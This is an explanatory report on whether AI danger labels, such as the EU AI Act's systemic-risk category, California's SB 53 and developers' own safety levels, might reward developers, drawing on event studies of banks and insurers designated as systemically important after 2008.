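# Can designating AI systems as dangerous reward their developers?

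## What a danger label is and how it could pay

A danger label is any public statement, by a government or by a developer itself, that an AI system or its maker poses a serious risk. Some danger labels are designations, in which an authority formally puts a named firm, model or activity into a legal category with consequences. The European Union has a category for AI models "with systemic risk". California has one for large frontier developers, meaning large companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability. A US executive order of June 2026 called for a classified test to identify models with advanced hacking skills. The developers Anthropic and OpenAI also grade the danger of their own models.

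Officials mostly use danger labels to restrain developers, but investors, customers, engineers and lenders may also act on them. An investor who hears that government testers found a model able to break into computer networks learns that it has a skill other firms may pay for, because they want to find their own weak points before attackers do. A customer may reason the same way or may be scared off. Some engineers may want to work on the most powerful systems, while others may want no part in them. Lenders may charge the developer less interest if they conclude that the government would not let it fail. A label could therefore leave a developer better off, which would give developers a reason to seek one. There is little direct evidence on whether this happens in AI. The best-measured comparison is the designation of banks and insurers as systemically important after the 2008 financial crisis.

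### Systemically important firms

In September 2008 the US investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt, and banks around the world largely stopped lending to each other. The US government rescued the insurer AIG the day after the bankruptcy, and other governments rescued banks over the following months. These rescues strengthened the belief that some firms are "too big to fail", meaning that a government will save them because their collapse would do too much harm. A lender who believes this about a firm treats its debt as partly insured by taxpayers and accepts lower interest. Economists call the expected but unpromised rescue an implicit guarantee. It creates moral hazard, because a lender who expects the state to pay has little reason to watch what the firm does with the money.

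Regulators responded by naming these firms and putting stricter rules on them. A systemically important financial institution (SIFI) is a firm whose failure authorities think could damage the whole financial system. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the large economies, names such firms at the international level. According to the FSB's *2025 List of Global Systemically Important Banks* (2025), it published measures to address the systemic and moral hazard risks of SIFIs in November 2011, and in the same publication named an initial group of global systemically important banks (G-SIBs). In 2013 it added nine global systemically important insurers (G-SIIs). It later dropped the insurer list and now publishes a narrower one, of insurers that must plan for their own orderly failure.

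Regulators still publish a new edition of the bank list every November. The Chinese business news service 第一财经, in *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026), reported that the edition of 25 November 2026 has the same 29 banks as the year before. Regulators use 13 indicators to score each bank on its size, its links to other institutions, how hard it would be to replace, its complexity and its cross-border business, then sort the banks into five buckets by score. JPMorgan Chase is the only bank in the fourth bucket, and the fifth is empty. A bank in the lowest bucket must hold extra capital equal to 1% of its risk-weighted assets, rising to 1.5% in the second bucket and 2% in the third. For a bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, each percentage point means $10 billion more of shareholders' money.

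Besides capital, the burden includes total loss-absorbing capacity, resolvability and tougher supervision, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2024). Loss-absorbing capacity is a stock of debt whose holders take the losses if the bank fails, and resolvability means that authorities could wind the bank down without a panic. Both are meant to make a rescue unnecessary. The FSB cannot compel anyone, so its member countries write the rules into their own law.

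The United States also has its own designation process. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a committee of regulators led by the Treasury secretary, which can designate financial firms other than banks as systemically important. Designation requires a two-thirds vote, including the secretary's, and puts the firm under Federal Reserve supervision. FSOC designated AIG, GE Capital and Prudential Financial in 2013 and MetLife in 2014. MetLife lost its designation after suing the council, and the other three had also lost theirs by the end of 2018.

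With the first list in 2011, governments confirmed which banks they thought the world could not do without, which made a rescue look more likely. They had also announced rules meant to let those banks fail safely, which made a rescue look less likely. A lender could reasonably have drawn either conclusion, and the measurements conflict on which one investors drew.

### The AI labels in force in late 2026

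The EU's AI Act has the most developed scheme. The label applies to a model, but the duties fall on the company that provides it. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, as amended in July 2026, a general-purpose model belongs to the systemic-risk category if it has "high impact capabilities". The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). 10,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second, would take about a month to do that many. The Commission can also place a model in the category by its own decision, with or without an alert from its panel of scientific experts, if it judges the model's capabilities or impact to be equivalent. Under the same article, the Commission must amend the compute threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, for instance when algorithms improve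 or hardware becomes more efficient.

Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the developer must ordinarily start the process by notifying the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. With the notification, the developer may argue that its model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk despite meeting the condition. The developer bears the burden of proof, and the classification stands if the Commission finds the argument insufficient. A developer whose model the Commission designated by its own decision can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons. The Commission must also ensure that a list of the models in the category is published and kept up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets. This list matters a good deal to whether developers are rewarded, since investors and customers cannot react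 to a notification they never see.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* requires the provider to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave). The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from attack. These duties are in addition to the documentation and copyright rules that apply to every provider of a general-purpose model.

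Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that the Commission can now restrict a model's access to the European market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By late November, the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents, while civil society groups complained that the most demanding obligations still depend on what providers declare about themselves (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Commission seems to have made less progress on designating models on its own judgement. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, reported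 from an internal document that it had put off work on the criteria. It is also unsettled whether the category covers models that a developer uses only in-house. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that such models may still fall under the Act.

Systemic risk in the AI Act differs from the systemic risk posed by banks. A systemically important financial institution (SIFI) is dangerous if it fails. Under the Act, the risk comes from what a model can do and from harm that spreads through the products built on it, so a model could pose systemic risk even if its developer is financially healthy. The obvious remedy for a failing bank is to keep it running, whereas the remedy for a dangerous model may be to switch it off.

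California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026 and attaches its label to companies. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), a frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure. It counts as "large" if it and its affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. No official names the companies, so each developer has to work out for itself whether it meets the definition. According to the law firm ZwillGen, all frontier developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new model. Large ones must also write, publish and follow a safety framework. The law also has rules on safety incidents and whistleblowers.

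To meet opposition, California legislators lightened the bill's original burden by raising the revenue threshold from $100 million and dropping a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. An analysis for the California Legislature puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation, whereas the European ceiling of 3% would be $300 million for a developer with $10 billion in revenue. The state's technology department must recommend any updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. New York has also passed frontier AI legislation. The law firm Pillsbury notes that a bipartisan draft bill in Congress in June 2026 would temporarily override certain state AI laws.

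President Trump created the federal scheme by executive order on 2 June 2026. The order introduced the term "covered frontier model" and gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests for advanced cyber capabilities and set the threshold at which a model qualifies. The director of the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, makes the designation, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*. Participation is voluntary. Participating developers can have their models assessed, give the government access for up to 30 days before release to "trusted partners", and help choose those partners, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Under its own terms, the order cannot be read as a basis for mandatory licensing, but Ropes & Gray's *Trump's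 AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) warns that the review windows and the trusted-partner tier could become something everyone expects of a responsible developer. A firm will presumably volunteer only if it expects to benefit from the label or to be worse off for refusing, so the scheme's take-up would be weak evidence of whether the label benefits developers.

Developers' own labels came before most of these laws. Anthropic introduced its AI Safety Levels in 2023, modeled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each level is a set of safeguards that the company ties to dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could enable serious harm. In May 2025 it applied level 3 to Claude Opus 4, with stronger protection against theft of the model and filters meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Under the April 2025 version of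 its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It rates a model "High" if the model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and commits to putting sufficient safeguards in place before release. A higher level, "Critical", covers wholly new routes to such harm.

Anthropic and OpenAI each set their own scale, run or commission the tests and announce the result, and both have since revised the documents behind their scales. Both have also applied a level as a precaution. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had not established that Claude Opus 4 needed level 3, only that it could no longer rule this out, and OpenAI said something similar when it first treated a product as High in biology. These labels are therefore somewhat weaker evidence of capability than their names suggest. But they now carry some legal weight, because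 a large frontier developer that breaks its own published framework risks a penalty under SB 53.

### Adding up the gains and costs

The possible effects on a developer fit into one sum:

change in value = expected rescue + news about capability + shelter from rivals + help in recruiting − compliance cost − lost customers and liability

By this accounting, a danger label rewards a developer only if the gains it brings exceed the losses. Much of the loose talk about labels as free advertising ignores the losses.

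Expected rescue is the term that banking researchers understand best. Suppose investors see a 10% chance that a firm will one day be unable to repay $20 billion of debt, and a label raises the chance of a government rescue in that event from 30% to 50%. The label is then worth 0.10 × 0.20 × $20 billion, or $400 million, before discounting for time. Existing lenders gain immediately, and the firm gains when it takes out new loans at lower rates. A capital surcharge, by contrast, makes lenders safer at some cost to shareholders. The same news can therefore move a firm's share and debt prices in opposite directions, so a study of only one can mislead.

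News about a model's capability matters only to the extent that people did not already know it. People learn very little about a leading developer from a compute threshold, because anyone who follows the industry can guess that its main models exceed 10^25 operations. They could learn much more from an intelligence agency's secret test if the result became public. The effect can also be negative, since investors may lower their valuation of the company if everyone expects a new model to earn a "High" rating and it does not.

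The same rule often imposes compliance costs on a company and shelters it from rivals. If a safety evaluation costs every developer $20 million, that is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that earns $10 billion and 20% for a competitor that earns $100 million, which gives the larger company an advantage. The size of that advantage depends on what triggers the rule. California's revenue threshold spares small developers the heavier duties, which reduces the advantage, while the European presumption is based only on compute and would cover a small company that trained a very large model.

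The effect on recruiting could be positive or negative, because a danger label might attract engineers or put them off. The last term covers lost buyers, including those a government orders to leave, as with the Pentagon's "supply chain risk" label on Anthropic. It also covers lawsuits, because a developer that has publicly rated its own model as dangerous will find it harder to argue in court that it could not have foreseen the harm.

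The sum is only an accounting tool and leaves out the label's effects on the public. A label could make a developer richer and still be good policy if it prevented enough harm. The main worry is that the reward will give firms an incentive to build systems that qualify for the label, or to advertise it, when officials meant them to be wary of it.

### How an event study works

Financial economists usually estimate such a total with an event study, which measures how far a share price moved around an announcement beyond what the market's own movement predicts. The simplest version uses one formula:

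AR = R − (a + b × market return)

R is the share's return on the day. The analyst estimates a and b by fitting a straight line to earlier data, often from about 200 trading days ending before the event. a is the share's typical return on a day when the market does not move, and b is how much the share tends to move for each 1% move in the market. AR, the abnormal return, is the remainder, which the study attributes to the announcement. Analysts often add up the abnormal returns of a few days around the event, in case the news leaked early or investors reacted slowly.

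Suppose a share has a = 0.02% and b = 1.3. On the day of a designation, the market rises by 1% and the share by 2.5%. The predicted return is 0.02% + 1.3 × 1% = 1.32%, so the abnormal return is 1.18%. For a company worth $50 billion, that is $590 million. But shares also move for reasons unrelated to the market or the announcement. If this share's daily abnormal return has a standard deviation of 1.5%, then 1.18% is well within its usual variation and is not evidence that the designation raised the share price.

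Researchers usually reduce this noise by averaging over many firms. With 29 independent firms, the noise in the average would fall to 1.5% / √29, or about 0.28%, and an average abnormal return of 1.18% would be a very clear result. But large banks named on the same day are not independent, because their share prices tend to rise and fall together even after the adjustment for the market. If their abnormal returns have an average correlation of 0.3, the noise in the average is about 0.85%, and 1.18% is no longer a clear result. Studies of the same list can disagree simply because they handle this correlation differently.

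Anticipation also makes a label's effect harder to measure from share prices. If investors put a probability p on a designation that would change a firm's value by D, the price already includes p × D, and the announcement moves it by only (1 − p) × D. A label that adds 2% to a firm's value, and that investors thought 90% likely, raises the price by only 0.2% when it is announced. The G-SIB list is now an extreme case. The method is public and the 2026 edition named the same banks as the one before, so the only possible surprises were in the buckets, where BNP Paribas moved up one and the Japanese bank MUFG moved down one. A small abnormal return on such a day is compatible with a label that is worth a great deal or nothing. Early lists, unexpected names and court rulings are better events to study.

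An event study also measures only the combined effect of a designation. In November 2011 the FSB published its first list of banks together with the measures they would face, so share prices alone can't be used to separate the value of an expected rescue from the cost of the capital. Researchers try to estimate these effects separately by comparing firms that a rule should affect differently, or by looking at debt as well as shares.

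A more basic difficulty is that several AI developers were private companies when these labels arose, so they had no daily share price. A private company's valuation changes when it raises money, perhaps months apart, and each new valuation reflects everything that has happened since the last round. A newly listed company has a share price but not yet enough history to estimate a and b. Other developers are divisions of very large listed firms, so any effect on the parent's share price is smaller. If the AI division makes up 5% of the parent's value, a label that raises the division's value by 10% moves the parent's shares by 0.5%, which is less than an ordinary day's noise.

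## What naming did to the share prices of banks and insurers

### Eleven banks in 1984

Investors first had to price such a label in 1984, when there was no official list of important banks and no special rules for them. The federal government had bailed out Continental Illinois, the seventh-largest bank in the United States. In September the Comptroller of the Currency, Todd Conover, who supervised national banks, defended the bailout before Congress. According to the R Street Institute, *The Wall Street Journal* reported him as saying that the government would not currently let any of the 11 largest banks fail. The bailout had protected Continental's creditors, but its shareholders had lost everything. Shareholders in the 11 banks could therefore expect to gain only indirectly, through cheaper borrowing by the banks.

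*Deposit Insurance and Wealth Effects* (O'Hara and Shaw, 1990), an event study of the announcement, found that the protected banks gained value and the banks left out lost it. According to *How Much Did Banks Pay to Become Too-Big-to-Fail* (Brewer and Jagtiani, 2011), the protected banks had an average abnormal return of 1.3% on the day, with the highest returns at the riskiest and very largest. The median return at the other banks was −0.22%, and those just under the cutoff lost the most.

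The differences between banks are more informative than the average change in share price. The riskiest banks rose most, as we would expect if investors were pricing in a rescue, because a guarantee is worth most to a bank that may need it. Banks just below the cutoff fell, although general good news about banking should have raised their share prices too. They may have fallen because investors had previously given them some chance of a rescue and now knew where the cutoff was.

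Investors also may not read a label as the official who applied it intended. They reacted to the *Journal*'s version of the policy, which O'Hara and Shaw show was different from the one Conover intended. Allen, Cyree and colleagues (2018) note in *An Event Study Analysis of Too-Big-to-Fail After the Dodd-Frank Act* that the reaction extended to all the banks the *Journal* had identified, including some that Conover's office did not regulate.

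One day's trading in 11 banks is a small sample. The 1.3% gain may also understate the guarantee's value, because the bailout came months before the testimony and prices probably already reflected part of it. But the episode is unusually useful because Conover promised protection without attaching a capital surcharge or extra supervision, so the gain comes close to measuring the value of the expected rescue alone.

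Over the next two decades, banks behaved as if this status was worth buying. Brewer and Jagtiani studied mergers between 1991 and 2004, eight of which took the combined bank past $100 billion in assets, the size at which people commonly considered a bank too big to fail. They estimate that the buyers in those eight deals paid at least $15 billion extra, or nearly $2 billion per deal. The combined share value of buyer and target also rose more in these deals than in others. Brewer and Jagtiani acknowledge that some of the extra money may have paid for the increased market power and political influence of a bank that size. The $100 billion threshold was also approximate, because regulators had never published one.

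### Insurers before and after AIG

By 2008, investors had been expecting governments to rescue large banks for more than twenty years, so they could learn little about rescues from a list of important banks. Insurers are a cleaner test because no national government had rescued a large insurer before the US government bailed out AIG in September 2008. Until then, investors had probably put almost no value on the possibility of a rescue. If they came to believe afterwards that a rescue was possible, nearly all of its value should show up as abnormal returns.

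Dewenter and Riddick's *What's the value of a TBTF guaranty* (2018) found average abnormal returns of 14% for insurers on the FSB's list over a series of announcements, while other large insurers showed no significant change. An earlier draft, which they summarized under the same title on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, put the average at 11.7% over eight announcements, from the AIG bailout to the publication of the names in July 2013. Those returns added $17.2 billion to the insurers' market value. The riskiest insurers gained the most, as the riskiest banks had in 1984. The guarantee was also worth more in countries with weaker insurance supervision, possibly because investors there expected the new rules to constrain insurers less.

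No other study of a designation has found such a large reward, but most of it came before anyone was designated. The first of the eight events was the $85 billion bailout of AIG, which showed that the US government would save an insurer. Dewenter and Riddick also found that investors had priced in the benefits as much as a year before the names came out. Investors seem to have bid up the shares because they learned that governments rescue insurers of this kind, which the designations later confirmed.

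Zanghieri (2015), in *Systemic Risk Regulation*, found a much less favorable result. He was an economist at Generali, one of the nine insurers on the list, which had an interest in evidence that the label was a burden. His sample is larger, though, with 121 insurers against Dewenter and Riddick's 30 (eight of the nine on the list, plus 22 others). He measured abnormal returns over two days around each of five announcements. The first was in 2011, well after the AIG bailout, and the last came after the naming and gave the first details of the capital requirement. In the table, "other international insurers" are large groups with substantial business abroad that the FSB did not name.

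| Date | News | The nine insurers | Other international insurers | Remaining insurers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 November 2011 | Supervisors describe which insurance activities create systemic risk | −1.31% | −1.08% | +0.36% |
| 10 January 2012 | The FSB says it will extend its framework for banks to insurers | +2.94% | +1.86% | +0.32% |
| 31 May 2012 | Supervisors propose a method for choosing the insurers | −0.23% | −0.24% | +0.05% |
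| 18 July 2013 | The FSB publishes the nine names | −0.20% | +0.19% | −0.15% |
| 16 December 2013 | Supervisors propose how to calculate the capital requirement | −0.82% | +0.44% | −0.61% |

The only clear gain came in January 2012, when the FSB announced that insurers would get the same kind of treatment as banks, without saying what it would cost. Publishing the names had no significant effect. By then, investors had apparently known for a year and a half which insurers to expect. When investors learned how supervisors would calculate the capital requirement, the nine named insurers lost value, but the other international insurers did not.

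Excluding the day of the naming, the nine insurers' four other returns add up to a gain of 0.58%. Zanghieri estimates the net effect relative to the other international insurers at −0.18%. Even the gain in January 2012 is somewhat uncertain. It is highly significant on one of his two tests, but the test that corrects for insurers' shares moving together gives a p-value of 0.13, so a gain this large would occur by chance about one time in eight.

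His comparison between insurers is more convincing. In January 2012, an insurer whose debt was 20 percentage points higher as a share of its capital gained about 1.4 points more than an otherwise similar one. In December 2013, it lost about 0.6 points more. Heavily indebted insurers would benefit most from a rescue but would also find it hardest to raise new capital, so these results would be consistent with investors weighing both. The comparison covers only 38 insurers, but unrelated news would be unlikely to produce this pattern.

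Most of the gap between 14% and 0.58% probably comes from the choice of events. Dewenter and Riddick counted the bailout and stopped before the capital proposal, while Zanghieri left out the bailout and included the proposal. Share prices also swung so widely around the bailout that a single date from that autumn can dominate a total. Zanghieri cites a study by Safa, Hassan and Maroney which found that insurers' shares stood 4% above their predicted level the day after AIG's first bailout and 7% below it just after the second. The rescue of AIG probably made the largest insurers more valuable, but it is hard to say by how much. The designation that followed seems to have been worth very little to their shareholders once they could estimate its cost.

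### The global list of banks

Moenninghoff, Ongena and Wieandt (2015), in *The perennial challenge to counter Too-Big-to-Fail in banking*, tried to separate the effect of being named a G-SIB from the effect of the rules that came with it. They studied how the share prices of the 300 largest banks in 52 countries responded to 12 announcements made between 2008 and 2011, while regulators were developing the G-SIB scheme. Some announcements were about the rules, and others were about which banks would be designated. News of the rules lowered the value of the banks they would apply to. Official designation raised it, but only enough to offset part of the loss, so shareholders were worse off overall.

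The Swiss Finance Institute's *Is the New Regulation for Global Systemically Important Banks Effective* also tests whether the gain from designation came from an expected rescue. A bank that the government partly owns already has a likely rescuer, so designation should add less to its value. The share prices of banks with higher government ownership did react less positively. Prestige could also raise a bank's share price when it joins a list of the world's most important banks, but that effect would not obviously depend on who owns the bank.

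Banks with higher capital surcharges also gained less from designation. This fits the same explanation, but it means that the study did not fully separate the effect of the name from the effect of the costs, because investors still learned something about costs on the designation dates, especially when the November 2011 list came out. The name alone may therefore have been worth somewhat more than the study's estimate.

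*The importance of being systemically important financial institutions* (Bongini, Nieri and Pelagatti, 2015) examined the same list and found no uniform reaction among investors. It covered 70 of the world's largest banks and three announcements: the selection method and capital requirements, the first list of 29 institutions, and the updated list of 28. Banks with a lot of capital had positive abnormal returns, while banks with little had negative ones. Being named costs almost nothing for a bank that already holds enough capital to meet the surcharge, whereas a weaker bank has to raise money from its shareholders. An average over both kinds of bank can be near zero even if the announcement had a large effect on each.

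Allen and colleagues reviewed this study and two others, by Abreu and Gulamhussen and by Kleinow and colleagues, and concluded that all three show the November 2011 list was a non-event. However, *On Becoming an O-SII* (Andrieș, Nistor and colleagues, 2019) repeated the analysis for 28 of the banks and found negative abnormal returns, which became highly significant over the following five days. Researchers have thus found a gain, a loss and no effect when largely the same banks were named.

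One reason is that the official list contained little news. In November 2009 the *Financial Times* had published a leaked list of 24 institutions, and 19 of its banks made up about two-thirds of the official list two years later. The official list also came out in the middle of the euro-area debt crisis, when bank shares were moving sharply for other reasons, so the result depends heavily on the researcher's choice of market index, comparison group and number of days. The leak might be a better event to study, because it gave names without rules. Kleinow and colleagues found no reaction to a *Financial Times* leak, while Andrieș and colleagues found an insignificant gain on the day and significant losses afterwards.

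Even the cost of the rules is hard to see in share prices. In September 2014 the US Federal Reserve proposed new capital requirements for systemically important firms. *Systematically Important Banks and Increased Capital Requirements in the Dodd-Frank Era* (Lutz, 2015) found that the firms' shares fell at first but the effect disappeared after three days.

### Europe's national lists

The European Union also designates banks that matter to a single country's economy, which it calls "other systemically important institutions". Depending on the country, such a bank may have to hold no extra capital or as much as 2% of its risk exposure. The European Banking Authority published the first official list, of 173 institutions, on 25 April 2016. Most had no shares of their own to study because they were unlisted or subsidiaries, and Andrieș and colleagues studied 54 banks.

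Those banks had an average abnormal return of −1.04% on the day of the announcement, but they gained 3.26% over the seven trading days centered on it. Andrieș and colleagues conclude that investors first saw the burden of tighter regulation and then, within days, the advantage of being too big to fail.

There are reasons to doubt that change of mind. By 2016 bank investors were already familiar with the idea of too big to fail. Most national authorities had already submitted their own lists, and every bank on those lists appeared on the official one. The later gains also depend on which banks and dates are used. When Andrieș and colleagues left out the largest bank in each country, the average return over the five days after the announcement turned negative, though not significantly. When they used the dates of the national lists instead, they found an average return of −0.63% on the day,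 which was significant on only one of four tests, and clearer losses over the next five days. Other news in late April 2016 could have caused the rebound.

Supervisors chose some banks by a published formula and others by their own judgment, which investors could not easily predict. The banks chosen by judgment fell further on the day, as expected if designation was unwelcome and came as a surprise. They also rose more over the next five days, which fits the idea of a delayed reward. Banks with less capital also did better over those five days, the opposite of what Bongini and colleagues found for the global list. Investors may have worried less about weak banks in 2016 because some countries required no extra capital from them.

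Andrieș and colleagues also cite work by Bekaert and Breckenfelder, who found that banks on the national lists lost value relative to other banks, with cumulative returns reaching −30% after two quarters. A capital buffer of at most 2% can hardly have cost shareholders that much, and over six months much other news could have affected the two groups differently. The relative loss supports the view that designation was a burden, but its size is not a reliable measure of how much designation cost shareholders.

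By contrast, when the European Central Bank named the banks it would supervise directly from 2014, their shares rose significantly that day and again the next. Andrieș and colleagues also attribute this rise to investors' belief that the banks were too big to fail. Investors may have welcomed a stricter supervisor as well, in which case the label raised share prices because the oversight was credible.

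### MetLife's day in court

On 30 March 2016 a US federal court struck down MetLife's designation as arbitrary and capricious, because FSOC had not weighed the cost of regulation to MetLife against the benefit to financial stability. *The Value of Systemic Unimportance* (Naubert and Tesar, 2019) estimates that the ruling raised MetLife's value by $1.4 billion, or 3.4%. If designation were a net reward, losing it should have lowered MetLife's value. The shares of AIG, which was still designated, also had a significant positive abnormal return that day, presumably because investors thought AIG was now more likely to lose its designation too.

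MetLife had claimed in its complaint that designation would cost it $8 billion, almost a fifth of the company's value of about $41 billion implied by Naubert and Tesar's figures. The ruling raised its market value by much less, $1.4 billion, but the two numbers are not directly comparable because the share price already reflected some chance that MetLife would end up free of the label. If, for example, the ruling, which the government could appeal, raised that chance from 40% to 80% in investors' eyes, the full burden would be $1.4 billion / 0.4, or $3.5 billion. For the burden to have been $8 billion, the ruling would have to have raised the chance by only 17.5 percentage points, which seems too little for an outright win.

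MetLife had also begun to reduce the burden in January 2016, when it announced a plan to separate much of its US retail life insurance business. Money and Banking's *Too Big to Fail* links that plan to MetLife's fear of higher capital requirements. If investors already expected a smaller and less regulated MetLife, the court ruling saved it less than it would have saved the original company. The evidence also comes from one firm on one day, although AIG's gain makes a coincidence less likely.

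Prudential Financial put the added compliance costs of its designation at $135 million a year, according to Kress in *The Last SIFI*. If investors discount future costs at 10% a year, a permanent cost of that size has a present value of $1.35 billion before tax, about the same as MetLife's gain. This is only a rough check on that gain, because Prudential had an interest in a high figure and its estimate does not include the cost of holding more capital.

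### Four ways out

None of the four firms that FSOC designated wanted the label. GE Capital, the finance arm of General Electric, did the most to lose it. According to Kress, it shrank by more than half and greatly reduced its reliance on short-term borrowing, and FSOC released it in 2016. AIG shrank by about 10% and was released in 2017. MetLife continued with its separation even after winning in court, and became nearly 20% smaller. The government dropped its appeal in January 2018.

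A firm can have several reasons for selling a business, but some shareholders openly pushed firms to escape the designation. Brookings' *The heavy burden of being labelled systemically important* describes how the investor Carl Icahn bought a large stake in AIG and argued that it should sell or spin off enough units to avoid the burden. The hedge fund Hudson Executive Capital did something similar at CIT, a bank that had grown past $50 billion in assets, the level at which US law then automatically treated banks as systemically important. CIT's chief executive had seemed comfortable with the status, but Hudson wanted the bank back below that level.

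In the 1990s, the merging banks had paid extra to cross an unofficial threshold that brought an expected rescue and no additional rules. After 2010 the threshold was official and came with rules, and these investors, who held shares in firms not far above it, wanted those firms to drop back below it.

Prudential was released in October 2018 without having shrunk. Since its designation in 2013, its total assets had grown by 17%, its derivatives by 37% and its repurchase agreements, a form of short-term borrowing, by 45%. Kress argues that Prudential simply waited for regulators who disliked designation, and that FSOC broke its own procedures by releasing a firm that had become more systemically important. Naubert and Tesar's results suggest that investors also noticed that political change could free firms from designation. They found significant abnormal returns for systemically important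 firms on the day after the November 2016 presidential election, although the election also changed expectations about taxes, interest rates and much else.

Prudential kept growing for the five years it waited, which it could not have done if designation had been ruinous. GlobalCapital's *Despite losing Sifi designation, AIG is still too big to fail* similarly argues that the label was punitive enough to make GE Capital change its whole business model but seemed to leave other firms mostly unharmed.

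### Gaining on the way in and on the way out

The finding that designation made insurers more valuable is compatible with the finding that MetLife became more valuable by losing it, if investors who had learned to expect a rescue still expected one after the label was removed.

In a hypothetical example, a guaranteed government rescue would be worth $10 billion to an insurer's shareholders. At first, investors see no chance of one. Then the government saves a similar firm and regulators begin to discuss systemically important insurers. Investors raise their estimate of the chance to 30%, which adds $3 billion to the insurer's value. Regulators later announce rules that cost the insurer $2 billion, leaving it $1 billion better off. Then a court removes the label. If investors think the government would still step in, and lower their estimate only to 25%, the insurer loses $0.5 billion in expected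 rescue value but saves $2 billion in costs, for a further gain of $1.5 billion.

The example assumes that investors still expect rescues after the label is removed, and some evidence supports this. Money and Banking argues that too big to fail developed well before FSOC existed and does not depend on its designations, because the government had shown in the crisis that it would use every legal tool to protect the creditors of large firms. Congress later tried to end such rescues through the Dodd-Frank Act, which, together with the rules that followed, stopped the Federal Reserve from making emergency loans to individual firms. Allen and colleagues followed 55 banks through nine steps of this process, expecting the reverse of what happened in 1984. They found very little reaction among the largest banks. On the day the ban on loans to individual firms entered the law, 11 banks lost value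 significantly, eight of them from the group of smallest banks in the sample. Allen and colleagues also cite research by Gao, Liao and Wang, who found that the six biggest US banks gained as the act moved through Congress, while large financial firms in general lost. Investors apparently did not believe that the law would make the government let the biggest banks fail.

Timing explains much of the remaining disagreement. When the FSB named banks in 2011, investors already expected rescues and the capital surcharge was the news, so a small loss or no reaction is unsurprising. When it started to single out insurers, the idea of rescuing one was only a few years old and nobody knew what the rules would cost. The firms on each list also differed from one another. Being named was worth less to a bank that was already partly or wholly state-owned, and the rules cost more for a bank that was short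 of capital. A study's average therefore depends on how many of each kind are in its sample.

A designation is therefore most likely to raise a firm's share price if it is the first sign that a government would support such firms, and if the rules come later or cost the firm little.

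## What naming did to borrowing costs and risk-taking

Lenders have more to gain from a rescue than shareholders do. In the bailouts of 2008 and 2009, the rescued banks' shareholders generally lost their money while the creditors got theirs back in full, as Duffie recalls in *Still Too Big to Fail?* (2020). If naming a bank makes a rescue look more likely, the effect should be clearest in its borrowing costs.

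### How an expected rescue lowers interest

A bank's credit spread is the interest it pays above the rate on a safe investment. Roughly,

credit spread ≈ p × (1 − π) × L

where p is the probability that the bank defaults within a year, π is the probability that the government then rescues its lenders, and L is the share of their money they lose if it doesn't. Falasconi (2025), in *Bailout Expectations, Default Risk and the Dynamics of Bank Credit Spreads*, derives this from what lenders receive in each case. They get everything back if the bank stays solvent, and also if it defaults and the government steps in. They lose money only if the bank defaults and no rescue comes, and the spread has to make up for that loss on average.

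Suppose a bank has a 2% chance of default, and lenders would lose half their money without a rescue. If nobody expects a rescue, the spread is 0.02 × 1 × 0.5 = 1%, or 100 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). If lenders put the chance of a rescue at 90%, the spread is 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.1%, or 10 basis points. According to Duffie, giant banks paid about that much for one-year funding before the crisis. On $100 billion of debt, the expected rescue saves this bank $900 million a year.

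If the chance of a rescue then falls from 90% to 80%, the spread doubles to 20 basis points, because the chance of no rescue has doubled from 10% to 20%. When lenders are nearly certain of a rescue, a small drop in their confidence produces a proportionally large rise in the spread the bank pays.

The same formula explains moral hazard. Suppose the bank moves into riskier business and its chance of default doubles to 4%. If nobody expects a rescue, its borrowing costs rise by $1 billion a year, which is a strong reason to stay out of that business. If lenders put the chance of a rescue at 90%, the increase is only $100 million.

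But a low spread doesn't prove that lenders expect a rescue, because the regulators who named banks also made them hold more capital, which lowers p. To learn anything about π, researchers must either estimate p separately or find an event that changed the prospect of a rescue without changing the rules.

### Crash insurance on bank shares

Ngo and Puente-Moncayo (2024), in *What Can Volatility Smiles Tell Us About the Too Big to Fail Problem?*, looked for such an event and used put option prices to measure its effect. A put is the right to sell a share at a fixed price. If that price is well below today's, the put pays out only after a steep fall, so it works as crash insurance. Traders express an option's price as an implied volatility, the amount of share-price movement that would justify it. When these crash-insurance puts have a higher implied volatility than a put whose fixed price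 equals today's share price, investors are paying extra for the insurance.

Ngo and Puente-Moncayo took six such puts for each bank, subtracted the implied volatility of the put at today's price from that of each, and added up the differences to get a number they call tail risk. If the put at today's price has an implied volatility of 30% and the other six have 31%, 32% and so on up to 36%, tail risk is 21 percentage points, or 0.21. Tail risk averaged 0.158 for the large banks in their sample and 0.298 for the small ones.

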